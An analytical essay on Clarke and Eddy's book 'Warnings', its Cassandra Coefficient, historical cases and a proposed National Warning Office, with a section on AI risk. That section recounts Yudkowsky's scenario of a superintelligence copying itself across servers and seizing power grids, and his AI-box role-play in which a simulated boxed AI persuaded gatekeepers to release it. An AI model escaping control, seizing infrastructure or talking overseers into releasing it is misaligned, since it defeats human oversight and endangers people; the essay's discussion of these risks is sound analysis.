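# Richard A. Clarke's proposals in "Warnings" for acting early on possible catastrophes, including AI

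## Why accurate warnings go unheeded

*Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017) is a book by Richard A. Clarke and R.P. Eddy, two former White House security officials, about disasters that somebody saw coming. They had noticed that inquiries into catastrophes often reveal that an expert had predicted the event and the people in charge had dismissed the warning. If this happens regularly, they reasoned, then finding such experts beforehand could save lives and money. In the first half of the book, they examine seven past cases for common features. In the second half, they use those features to assess seven people who were giving warnings when the book came out, including one about artificial intelligence. In a closing chapter, they propose how governments should organise themselves to listen.

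Clarke spent thirty years in the US government, ten of them in the White House, according to Kostich's report on his talk at MIT. He became national coordinator for security, infrastructure protection and counter-terrorism. Eddy was a director at the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and security policy, under Bill Clinton, and later ran the intelligence firm Ergo. Both had received warnings they did not know what to do with. In InsideHook's *‘Warnings’ Delivered by New Book* (2017), Eddy recalls a stranger in a foreign bar who asked him for asylum and said he was a scientist on a secret biological weapons programme. Eddy found him credible, but government specialists replied that the science did not yet allow what the man described. Eddy says it now does.

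Clarke is best known for warning the George W. Bush administration about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and people tend to assume that *Warnings* is really about him. He and Eddy deny this early in the book. Clarke shares credit for the warning with others, including the FBI agent John P. O'Neill and the CIA director George Tenet, and he explains their failure with a distinction from military intelligence. Strategic warning identifies an enemy's intent, while tactical warning identifies when, where and how the enemy will strike. By 2001 Clarke and his colleagues had strategic warning of al-Qaeda's plans but no tactical warning. He alleges that senior CIA staff deliberately did not tell the FBI and the White House that the hijackers were already in the country, a claim he admits is controversial. Even without the missing details, he thinks, the administration knew enough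 to do far more than it did. By the same reasoning, a government will act too late if it waits to learn when and where the next pandemic will start before preparing for it.

### Hearing, believing and acting

In Greek myth, Apollo gave the Trojan princess Cassandra the power to foresee disasters and cursed her so that nobody would believe her. In everyday English a "Cassandra" is now a person who worries too much, although the original Cassandra was right. Clarke and Eddy use the name for a recognised expert, led by data, whose accurate warning of disaster goes unheeded. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* reports that Clarke, at the MIT talk, ruled out "any old person off the street" and asked for someone who had studied the subject. A Cassandra Event is a disaster that happens after decision-makers ignore such an expert's warning or make only a token response to it.

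The seven past cases are Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of the Islamic State (ISIS), Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the financial crash of 2008. The seven current ones are artificial intelligence, genetic engineering, sea-level rise, pandemic disease, nuclear winter, the hacking of everyday internet-connected devices, and asteroid impacts.

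Clarke and Eddy argue that to avoid a Cassandra Event, a society must hear the warning, believe it, and act on it, in that order. Each step is hard, and failing at any one allows the disaster to happen. By their account, the Bush administration heard the warnings about al-Qaeda but did not fully believe them and did not act. They also describe officials who never dispute the evidence yet behave as though it were false, so only their later actions show whether they believed the warning. Clarke and Eddy put the chance of action close to zero when a response requires a lot of money. They use the term "ideological response rejection" for cases where an official rejects a forecast because the only sensible remedy is one he dislikes on principle, such as a new tax or regulation.

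Acting on a warning also means choosing a response, and an expert who is right about a danger may be wrong about how to prevent it. Robert Ford, the US ambassador to Syria, foresaw that a terrorist group would fill the vacuum left by the country's civil war, and he urged Washington to arm the moderate opposition. In his talk for Big Think, Clarke treats the rise of ISIS as proof of Ford's foresight. It is, but it does not prove that arming the opposition would have prevented the group's rise. In a review for The Washington Times (2017), the security analyst Joshua Sinai says the situation in Syria was much more complicated than "Warnings" allows, in part because the opposition Ford wanted to arm included substantial elements of the Muslim Brotherhood.

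### The causes of neglect

"Warnings" attributes competent people's failures at these steps to a set of recurring causes, which the book later turns into the Cassandra Coefficient, a checklist for judging new warnings. Six of these causes explain most of the failures.

Initial occurrence syndrome, which Clarke calls "first occurrence syndrome" in interviews, is the assumption that what has never happened never will. New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina is a clear example. In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke recounts how Ivor van Heerden, deputy director of Louisiana State University's hurricane centre, modelled storm surges and concluded that the city's levees could not withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina, which hit in August 2005. But the city had never flooded on that scale, and it was easier to assume that the future would resemble the recent past. Clarke thinks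 people mostly make this assumption unconsciously. Nobody defends it when asked, because everybody knows that unprecedented things happen.

A career without a disaster is weak evidence that the danger doesn't exist. Suppose that a flood of a certain size strikes once in 400 years on average. The chance that an official's forty-year career passes without one is (399/400)^40, or about 90 percent, so the official would probably have the same experience whether or not the danger existed.

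Often a precedent exists but people have forgotten it. A great tsunami struck Japan in 869, yet standard precautions took no account of it. The seismologist Yukinobu Okamura warned Japan's nuclear regulator that the Fukushima Daiichi plant lacked protection against such a wave, two years before the disaster of March 2011, according to InsideHook. (In interviews, Clarke says the warning came before the plant was built and the earlier tsunami was 400 years ago, but the other accounts are safer to rely on.) Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a blog post by a professional investor, is the fullest criticism of the book. It notes that the 2011 tsunami also killed people at official tsunami evacuation sites, so the mistake was not limited to the nuclear industry. It adds that operators at another Japanese nuclear site believed a similar warning and had adequate protection, so forgetting the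 869 tsunami cannot be the whole explanation. The reviewer complains that the only difference he could find in the book was that the successful warner seemed more confident, or perhaps louder.

Warnings about sea-level rise go unheeded more because nobody is responsible for acting on them than because people disbelieve them. James Hansen, a climate scientist long at NASA, warns that the sea could rise by five to nine metres, perhaps within fifty years, far more than the United Nations' climate panel predicts. No single official or agency would be held accountable for ignoring him. Clarke and Eddy call this diffusion of responsibility. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, Clarke imagines each of them thinking that the job is somebody else's, or at least not theirs alone.

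Agenda inertia is leaders' reluctance to drop the plans they came in with. The Bush team arrived in January 2001 with unfinished business from the elder Bush's presidency: Iraq, Russia, China and missile treaties. Four days in, Clarke sent a memo asking for an urgent cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda, which did not take place until September 4. Clarke's account of 2001 mainly describes officials' attachment to their existing plans. Garber (2017), who reviewed *Warnings* for the defence journal PRISM, explains agenda inertia slightly differently, as too many items competing for attention. More staff might relieve a shortage of time, but officials who are attached to their own programme will not find time for a rival one however many staff they have.

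A decision-maker may also lack the training to follow the evidence, which *Warnings* calls complexity mismatch. The book's example is Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst who worked out that Madoff's fund must be a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with the money of new ones. Clarke told Big Think that Markopolos went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, six times with formulas and charts that the lawyers there could not follow. Markopolos himself blamed the agency for not recruiting examiners who understood derivatives and quantitative finance, according to the Risk.net article *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*. He also said that about four hours of modelling were enough to show that Madoff's strategy could not produce the returns he reported.

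Bayesian Investor doubts that complexity explains why the SEC failed to act on Markopolos's warning about Madoff, arguing that many people in finance distrusted Madoff and that the SEC could have noticed this and asked them for a simple test without understanding any of the mathematics. Clarke's own account supports this objection. He says the central oddity was that Madoff's returns rose whether the market rose or fell, which a lawyer can understand. He also concedes that the SEC would have paid more attention if a lawyer its staff knew had introduced Markopolos. Complexity probably contributed to the failure, but so did the difference in standing between Madoff, who had chaired the NASDAQ stock exchange, and Markopolos, who was a stranger to the SEC.

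Clarke defines scientific reticence as scientists' reluctance to draw a conclusion before they have the kind of proof that repeated experiments supply. When Clarke and Eddy asked Hansen's critics what was wrong with his work, the critics said he was making leaps of faith, but they did not fault his data. Hansen replied that a proper experiment would require him to melt Greenland several times. If a catastrophe can happen only once, conclusive evidence comes only when it happens. This is a strong argument about how much proof to demand before taking precautions, but a weaker defence of any particular forecast, because a critic can accept every measurement and still reasonably doubt the model that uses them to predict sea-level rise. Garber's summary instead applies the term to a warner who rushes ahead without complete data or proper procedure, but Clarke's definition is the one that explains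 why sound warnings go unheeded.

Finally, officials may satisfice. The word ordinarily means settling for an option that is good enough, but in "Warnings" it means addressing an issue without solving it, such as by commissioning another study or taking a step far too small for the danger. Clarke says officials favour studies in response to warnings like Hansen's, because they can say they have done something while the work proceeds slowly or not at all. Satisficing is hard to spot from outside, since nobody refuses anything. It is also easy to allege. Bayesian Investor observes that "Warnings" quotes well-informed people who call pandemic precautions woefully inadequate, but that one would expect such complaints however well or badly the authorities were preparing. Judging whether a response is a token one requires a rough estimate of how large an adequate one would be.

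The six causes explain why people ignore a warning, but they don't show that the warning was right. An official with a full agenda and no mathematical training will turn away cranks for the same reasons he turns away Markopolos, and Clarke and Eddy themselves say that most predictions of doom deserve to be ignored.

### What "low-probability" means here

"Warnings" covers "high-impact events we are ignoring". Decision-makers discount these events, whatever their actual odds, often because the events lack a precedent. The common label "low-probability, high-impact" therefore fits them badly. A large asteroid impact is rare on a human timescale, although David Morrison, the NASA scientist who warns of one, points out that the Earth has suffered many. But the analyst who warned of the invasion of Kuwait thought that it was about to happen, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher whose warning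 the book examines, thinks that a catastrophe from AI is likely.

Clarke and Eddy write that nearly every expert expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement of AI far beyond human ability, within seventy years, and that most expect it by 2040. Bayesian Investor objects that fewer than half of experts predicted this, and suspects that they confused it with AI that only matches human ability. He is probably right that they overstated the agreement. Still, the passage shows that Clarke and Eddy count AI among the neglected dangers because of how officials treat it, and that they do not assume it is improbable.

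If everyone agrees that an event is very unlikely, the reason to prepare for it is the same as the reason to buy insurance. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $100 million a year, and it can make sense to spend up to about that much to remove the risk. But if an expert puts the chance at one in three and an official says the event will practically never happen, this calculation can't settle how much to spend until someone has looked into why their estimates differ. Sometimes the official has no estimate at all. Clarke reports that people giggle when he asks about asteroids, because they have seen the Bruce Willis films, and that they think of *The Terminator* when he mentions dangerous AI.

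### Making the search somebody's job

Several of these causes lie more in an official's situation than in his character. In his essay for The Penn Gazette, Clarke argues that the typical decision-maker's demanding job leaves little time to search broadly for additional problems. Government departments mostly set up an office for a danger after someone has discovered it. Exceptions such as the Epidemic Intelligence Service, whose "disease detectives" look for new and emerging illnesses, each keep to their own field. Clarke and Eddy conclude that someone must be assigned to do the broad search, and they propose a small National Warning Office in the White House for this purpose.

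Garber doubts that the government falls short in searching for dangers. He says NASA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and other agencies already employ people who understand the dangers in the book and are working on them, but who are short of money and sometimes respect. If he is right about asteroids and pandemics, those warnings have passed the first step and are stuck at the third, where another listener would help only if the people who control the budgets listened too. The book's case is stronger for dangers that no agency is responsible for. Whoever took the job would receive predictions from cranks as well as experts, and would need a way to tell them apart.

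## How the book judges a warning, and how AI fares

Clarke and Eddy use the Cassandra Coefficient, the checklist they drew from past cases, to tell experts from cranks. It has four components: the warning itself, the decision-makers who must react, the predictor, and the critics who reject the warning. Each component has several factors, 24 in all. An assessor considers the factors, then scores each component high, medium, low or absent.

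| Component | Factors |
|---|---|
| The warning | Response availability, initial occurrence syndrome, erroneous consensus, magnitude overload, outlandishness, invisible obvious |
| The decision-makers | Diffusion of responsibility, agenda inertia, complexity mismatch, ideological response rejection, profiles in cowardice, satisficing, inability to discern the unusual |
| The predictor | Proven technical expert, off-putting personality, data-driven, orthogonal thinker, questioner, sense of personal responsibility, high anxiety |
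| The critics | Scientific reticence, personal or professional investment, non-expert rejection, "now is not the time" fallacy |

Many of these are the causes of neglect, listed by name. Of the others, magnitude overload means that a disaster is too big for people to imagine, outlandishness means that it sounds like a film plot, and response availability means that somebody could do something about it.

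Clarke thinks the predictor matters most. In his Big Think talk, he describes an internationally recognised expert who has typically never forecast a disaster before and often runs the programme that collects the data. This person sees a pattern that colleagues have missed, feels personally responsible for raising the alarm, and becomes more strident when ignored. Clarke calls this combination of ability and anxiety "sentinel intelligence", a term he borrows from an Israeli psychiatrist. His example is a diner who smells smoke before anyone else and pulls the fire alarm, where another person would only mention the smell. He also expects a real Cassandra to welcome attempts to refute the warning. According to MIT News, he said that Cassandras repeatedly describe giving their data to other experts and challenging them to find the error, which nobody could.

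Critics give much more reason to doubt a forecast when they identify specific errors in its data or analysis than when they dismiss it out of hand. Critics paid by an industry with a stake in the matter also give much less reason for doubt, like the experts tobacco companies hired to say that smoking was harmless.

Garber reports that Clarke and Eddy disclaim any algorithm for the scores and rely on an analyst's subjective judgement of the factors, which he finds a little quaint in an age of machine learning. The meaning of a high score is also unclear. In their introduction, Clarke and Eddy say it suggests both that a warning is probably accurate and that people may well ignore it, which are two different claims. Joshua Sinai, reviewing the book for The Washington Times, takes the scores to show whether people will accept a warning, while an IBM blog post describes them as showing whether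 the disaster will happen.

### Yudkowsky's warning

The book's possible Cassandra on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "friendly AI". Clarke and Eddy set out his argument in a 2017 commentary for the technology site GeekWire. They expect people to keep pursuing superintelligence whatever anyone says, because it might solve problems as large as ageing and food shortages. A program that can rewrite its own code could go on improving itself, gradually or perhaps within a second of starting up. Humans dominate the planet because they are the smartest animals on it, so once a machine is smarter, they survive only at its whim.

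Yudkowsky thinks the machine could harm people without hating them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." He fears that it would copy itself to servers around the world and seize power grids, factories and anything else connected to the internet. He thinks safeguards will come too late once a program can broadly reprogram itself, so its designers must give it something like ethics from the start. He calls this friendly AI and has made it his life's work, although he expects to fail.

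Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, calls the book's account of these concerns fairly good. He objects that Clarke and Eddy overstate the agreement among experts and that they describe Yudkowsky as envisioning "checks and balances" to keep a growing AI under control. If machines surpass people as far as Yudkowsky predicts, McCluskey argues, this would work about as well as mice using checks and balances to control humans. The error matters because an official who believed the warning could then adopt a remedy that would fail if the warning were right.

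### Do the warners fit the profile?

Clarke's criteria fit Yudkowsky unevenly. By 2017 he was well known in Silicon Valley and in academic circles, but he fell some way short of the internationally recognised expert Clarke describes. Clarke and Eddy call him divisive, and he had neither a university degree nor a record of building the kind of system he was warning about.

Yudkowsky is also not data-driven in Clarke's sense. He relied on an argument, whereas Ivor van Heerden had models of storm surges and Harry Markopolos had Madoff's reported returns. The nearest Yudkowsky came to an experiment was a 2002 role-play described in The Spectator. In an online chat, he played an AI shut in a box and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him. At least two gatekeepers did so, although they knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous. This suggests that human gatekeepers can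 be persuaded, but it is not evidence about what a superintelligent machine would want. His defenders could answer, as James Hansen does about Greenland, that nobody can collect data on a catastrophe that happens once. But Hansen can point to a warm period more than 115,000 years ago when the seas stood several metres higher, and superintelligence has no such precedent.

Whether Yudkowsky meets the criterion of having made no earlier predictions depends on how one reads it. Clarke wants to exclude people who announce a different disaster every year, and Yudkowsky has spent his career warning about one. But he told Clarke and Eddy that superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away and that nobody knew which. That forecast can't be proved wrong for decades, so his record so far is little evidence either way.

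Yudkowsky's temperament fits Clarke's profile very well. He told Clarke and Eddy that this was "crunch time for the whole human species". Eight years later, he told Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that somebody has to say what is happening even if it puts people off. Only some of his critics address the substance of his warning. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* cites him and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead as smart people who believe preposterous things. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* objected on substance that language models no longer showed the rapid improvement of 2022 and 2023. Progress since then has overtaken that objection, but it was a claim about evidence, which is what Clarke asks of critics.

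Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio come closer to the profile. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Neither had a history of predicting disasters. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, recall that hundreds of machine-learning scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton and Bengio can also reason from capable systems that researchers can experiment on, as nobody could in 2017. The step from those systems to human extinction is still theoretical. Yann LeCun, who shared the same Turing Award, has dismissed the fear of extinction, so an official who only defers to recognised experts will get contradictory advice.

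At least as of 2017, the factors concerning the warning and the decision-makers clearly suggested that officials were likely to ignore a warning about AI, whether or not it was true. The danger was unprecedented and sounded like science fiction, few officials could follow the technical argument, and no international body could even keep track of the projects under way.

### Can the checklist tell true warnings from false ones?

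Clarke and Eddy chose their seven past cases after the disasters had happened, and they had no comparison group of experts who warned of disasters that never came. Evan, a Goodreads reviewer, calls this survivorship bias. Ralph Gonzalez, commenting on Clarke's article in The Penn Gazette, argues that someone who forecast a severe downturn for every major city on Earth would be right about a few but deserve no credit. The book praises an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, but McCluskey writes on Bayesian Investor that thousands of similarly competent people are always warning about some company. He ignores most of them because the warnings that turn out right look so much like the ones that turn out wrong.

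Clarke and Eddy do discuss some failed warnings, such as the millennium computer bug and the famines forecast for the 1970s, and somebody had to propose the factors before anyone could test them. But testing the factors requires false alarms as well as warnings that proved right.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University had already made a similar comparison across a smaller range of dangers. With a generation of hindsight, he judged 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had collected. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) lists asbestos, thalidomide, DDT and the flavouring MSG among them. According to the review in Resources, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, and that the two groups usually looked different from the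 start.

The source was the best sign of whether a warning was true. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared in isolation rather than amid a run of other health scares. How hard the sources or journalists pushed the story made no difference.

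Mazur's result supports Clarke's insistence on recognised experts working from data, but not the idea that stridency is a good sign. Even the main finding has exceptions. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* turned the public against DDT, was a writer and not a research scientist, and her readers had recently lived through a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. Hinton and Bengio again look better than Yudkowsky by Mazur's standard, although an open letter is not a report of ordinary research. Mazur's cases were also mostly hazards already in use, whose effects scientists could measure.

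Even a good test can mislead when true warnings are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 expert warnings are true, and that an assessor using the Coefficient flags 80 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. The assessor will flag 8 true warnings and 99 false ones, so a flagged warning has about a 7.5 percent chance of being right. That is far above the initial 1 percent and ample reason to pay for a closer look, but poor grounds for an expensive response. In a podcast that IBM quotes, Clarke gives advice that suits these odds, saying officials should try to disprove a warning and, if they cannot, monitor it.

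The answer depends heavily on the proportion of warnings that are true. If it were 18 in 31, as in Mazur's sample, the same test would be right about 92 percent of the time. But his cases had all become public controversies, and nobody knows what proportion of the warnings reaching a government office would be true. Nobody has measured the Coefficient's error rates either.

Some researchers think people worry too much about false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a danger that did not exist. They accepted only four as false alarms: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

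Their count of false positives is weaker evidence about warnings than it seems, because it includes only cases in which regulators had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the danger was absent. It leaves out the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism, which led to no regulation, but an office that sifts warnings would have to deal with claims like that one. False alarms can also do harm when governments act on them. The response to swine flu, for example, caused some deaths and drew resources from other health risks.

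### Truth and neglect

A more basic problem is that many of the factors cause people to ignore warnings from cranks and real experts alike. A crank with an outlandish theory and an unpleasant manner could therefore score highly on them.

The checklist can also underrate a correct warning. McCluskey, writing at Bayesian Investor, applied it to Madoff, one of the cases from which Clarke and Eddy derived it. He judged that ten of the 24 factors supported the warning, eight clearly did not, and six were unclear but probably did not. He scored the predictor high, the decision-makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low. He concluded that the book's advice would have led him to give warnings about Madoff a fairly low priority.

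The warning about Madoff scored low partly because initial occurrence syndrome did not apply, since there had been many Ponzi schemes before his. That history should have made the accusation easier to believe. A checklist that gives warnings points for novelty will give lower scores to true warnings about familiar kinds of disaster.

McCluskey expects that Clarke and Eddy would dispute some of his marks. They could fairly reply that they never proposed counting factors, and that the component Clarke thinks most important scored high. But then much depends on who does the scoring. McCluskey asks how he is supposed to learn the anxiety level of someone he has never met. He also considered several other warnings, including al-Qaeda's plans in the 1990s and the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide", a joke name for water, and his answer to each was a "firm 'maybe'". It would help to score truth and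 neglect separately, asking first whether the evidence holds up under expert attack and only then whether anyone is acting on it. Neglect would still count for something, because extra attention does the most good for problems that have been ignored.

Clarke and Eddy's own scoring does little to settle these doubts. Miles, another Goodreads reviewer, admired the Coefficient but found its application to the current cases "cursory and inconsistent" because each chapter ends with a grid of scores and hardly any account of how they were reached. He also wishes the book had separated natural disasters from man-made ones. An active fault will eventually produce an earthquake, but a particular war may never happen. The same is true of an AI catastrophe, which makes any forecast of one harder to score.

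A third reader, Shana Yates, points to Philip Tetlock's finding that specialists are often poor forecasters because they become attached to one theory. This is a reason not to rely on a single expert, even an eminent one, but it is a weaker objection to having experts identify a danger and explain how it would come about, then asking people with good forecasting records how likely it is.

### Whether anyone is listening

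In 2017 Clarke and Eddy declined to endorse any of the current warnings and left the verdict to the reader. Eddy has since endorsed one about AI. *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, by Nate Soares, quotes Eddy's endorsement of the 2025 book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky: "This is our warning. Read today. Circulate tomorrow. Demand the guardrails." It is a publisher's blurb and gives no reasons, but it is far less neutral than *Warnings*. The same page quotes a more guarded endorsement from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's joint AI centre. He doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but he allows that his doubt may be a failure of imagination and wants prudent steps against the worst case anyway.

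People have now heard the warning. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the book's website, collects remarks that US politicians of both parties made in the summer of 2025, one of whom called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". The site's owners had reason to pick the most favourable remarks, but politicians were not talking like this in 2017. AI companies' leaders issue warnings too. NDTV reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and no relation to Richard Clarke, told an Oxford audience in May 2026 that the world was failing to prepare for AI as it had failed to prepare for pandemics. He favoured slowing down but said that international competition stood in the way.

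Whether to believe the warning about AI is harder to settle, because experts disagree widely about timing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outdo very strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, said 2047.

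The two groups were predicting somewhat different things, and the panel answered about six months earlier, during a year of fast progress, but these differences are too small to explain a gap of some twenty years. Both groups were also forecasting what AI will be able to do, and people who agree on a date can still disagree about the danger. Clarke says that decision-makers respond to a warning by asking which other experts believe it. In 2017 the answer could have led them to dismiss a warning about AI, but today they would find that eminent people disagree.

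So the AI warning no longer fits the book's picture of a lone expert whom nobody listens to. Governments have heard it and some officials believe it, and the dispute is now over what would count as acting on it. Eddy asks for guardrails, while Yudkowsky says in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* that anything short of an effective international treaty to shut AI down is "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

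## The proposed National Warning Office

Clarke and Eddy propose a National Warning Office to search for neglected dangers. It would be part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of staffs that work directly for the president. Its small, elite team would sit outside the intelligence community (the CIA and similar agencies) but could tell those agencies what to collect and analyse. The office would have a deliberately vague mandate to look across all departments for new threats, because a precise list would leave out any danger that nobody had yet thought of. It would ignore chronic problems, such as obesity, and concentrate on possible impending disasters that no part of government is addressing.

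In his essay for The Penn Gazette, Clarke gives the office two further jobs. It should create working conditions that encourage qualified experts to dissent and give warnings, although he does not explain how it would protect someone whose boss wants silence. It should also assemble a small cadre of people from every cabinet agency, who would set up ways of sharing information and recognising "sentinel intelligence". Without the cadre, a few people in the White House would rarely meet a hurricane modeller or a seismologist.

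Clarke bases the proposed office on the Epidemic Intelligence Service because that service's permanent job is to search for new dangers. But its investigators usually start with people who are already ill, and they can take samples. A team looking for unprecedented disasters will often have only a model or an argument to examine, so it would have to rely much more on its judgment of the expert who presented it.

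Johnathan Proctor, a former senior analyst in the Pentagon's warning network, gives good reasons to keep the team out of the intelligence agencies. In *The Warning Renaissance* (2024), a study for the National Intelligence University, he writes that ordinary intelligence units face a constant demand for reports on current events, and that their analysts find it hard to challenge an assessment once they have settled on it. He concludes that such units are unlikely to do the whole job of warning. But he also doubts that a national office is tenable, because it would probably meet most of the obstacles that have troubled warning staffs inside the agencies. He prefers lower-level teams that bring analysts together with the officials who would have to act.

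### The Kuwait warning of 1990

A warning can fail even when it reaches the White House. Clarke and Eddy recount that in the summer of 1990, Charles Allen, the national intelligence officer for warning, used his power to send a formal "warning of war" straight to the president's fax machine. He had never used this power before in his long career, and the White House ignored him.

The Air Force officer Dennis Mitzel later interviewed Allen. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel 1997) reports that a week before Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August, Allen had concluded that it would attack. He relied mainly on images of Iraqi troops, which showed a force much larger than Iraq needed to seize Kuwait's share of the Rumaila oil field. President Bush's advisers preferred the personal assurances of Arab leaders that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. As late as 31 July, the leaders of Jordan and Egypt were telling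 Washington not to worry. James Baker, then secretary of state, later wrote that "no realistic calculation of his interests" could have foreseen a full-scale invasion.

Allen had direct access, good data and an official duty to warn. Officials heard him but did not believe him, so the failure came at the second of the book's three steps. Mitzel blames a widespread conviction that Arab states do not attack one another. He thinks Saddam's public speeches alone should have made the invasion look nearly certain by 17 July, though he chose his quotations seven years later, knowing which threats had been serious. The administration also had some reason to doubt a single officer. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, conceded in testimony discussed in the Los Angeles Times' *Why the U.S. Didn’t Know* that US agencies had badly misread Iraq's intentions after its war with Iran.

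In 1990, the year the warning about Kuwait failed, policymakers also ignored a formal intelligence estimate about Yugoslavia, where war broke out the next year. *Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) examines why. Clarke and Eddy describe a similar failure before Hurricane Katrina. By their account, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) simulated a comparable hurricane thirteen months earlier and predicted catastrophic damage, yet nobody strengthened the levees.

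The Kuwait case also shows that the office's mandate would be too narrow if it could take up only dangers that no part of government was addressing. Many people in the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department were working on Iraq in 1990. The SEC was responsible for catching Madoff, and the Army Corps of Engineers for the New Orleans levees. The office would have had to stay out of most of the American disasters that Clarke and Eddy use to argue for it. They could reply that a token response doesn't count as addressing a danger, which would fit their complaint about satisficing. But then the office would have to judge whether agencies such as the SEC and the Pentagon were doing their jobs. That is a much bigger task for a small team, and it would antagonize the agencies whose cooperation the office needs.

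### Getting officials to answer

Peter McCluskey writes in Bayesian Investor that the office seems cheap enough to be worth trying, but that the book offers little hope that it would make much difference. Rough arithmetic supports both points. An office that cost $5 million a year would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 20,000. But if officials hear half of all sound warnings, believe 30 percent of those they hear, and act on 20 percent of those they believe, they act on 3 percent of sound warnings. An office that made sure they heard every sound warning would raise this only to 6 percent, and it would change nothing in a case like Kuwait, where officials had already heard the warning.

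The National Warning Office would do more if it could also require officials to respond. Clarke and Eddy don't describe it as having this power, so the remedies that follow are inferences from their cases, not part of their plan.

Better access would help a little. Allen could fax the president, but the president's advisers still trusted King Hussein and President Mubarak over him. Proctor suspects that people romanticise the officer who bravely delivers bad news, and that a member of the decision-maker's inner circle may do better. Clarke similarly remarks that the SEC would have listened to a lawyer its staff knew. Placing the office in the White House would therefore be useful mainly if its director saw the president and senior staff often enough to earn their trust before an emergency.

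A duty to respond would probably help more. For each serious warning, the president could name one official who had to accept or reject it in writing by a deadline, give reasons, and say what evidence would change the decision. In July 1990, an official rejecting a warning that Iraq would attack Kuwait would have had to write that the administration was relying on Arab leaders' assurances and on a belief that Arab states don't fight each other. Someone could then have pointed out that in 1961 Britain had thought an Iraqi attack on Kuwait likely enough to send troops. This might not have changed anyone's mind, but it would have shown which assumption the decision depended on.

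The deadline would have to suit the danger, since a sixty-day limit would have been useless to Allen. The duty to reply would also have to be limited to a few warnings. In the earlier illustration of the Cassandra Coefficient, the checklist flagged 99 false warnings and 8 true ones. If each required a reply, departments would answer about twelve false warnings for every true one and would soon be sending form letters.

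Publishing the warnings and the replies would let outside experts look for errors and let Congress see who had decided what. Publication would not work for satellite images of troops, at least not right away, and an official who feared looking negligent might order another study to protect himself. Still, a dated record of what the office expected and why would help it defend itself when critics called the disasters it had prevented false alarms. Mitzel credits Britain with reading the threat to Kuwait correctly in 1961, for example, but nobody can prove that Iraq would have invaded if the British troops had not been there.

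### What governments have tried instead

Congress considered something closer to a standing warning body in 2022. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022) would have required the president to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days. A senior representative of the president and a FEMA official would have co-chaired it, and the director of national intelligence would have been a member. The senators named AI abuse as a potential emerging risk.

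The version that became law is weaker. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with people from a long list of departments. The list omits the director of national intelligence, although the two officials may add others, and the assessment provision includes no standing committee. The two officials had to report to Congress within a year and must report again every ten years.

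The Department of Homeland Security asked the research organisation RAND to do the first assessment. RAND (2024) covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. According to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the department published the report around the end of October 2024, some ten months after the deadline. RAND summarised the findings in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), and found the uncertainties about AI too large to say how much the risk was changing.

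The requirement was still in the U.S. Code in May 2026, in the section headed *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*. The next report is due by December 2033. A report every ten years is sensible for supervolcanoes, but the AI Futures Project judged in its November 2026 update that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The assessment also covers six familiar dangers, while the National Warning Office would search for unfamiliar ones.

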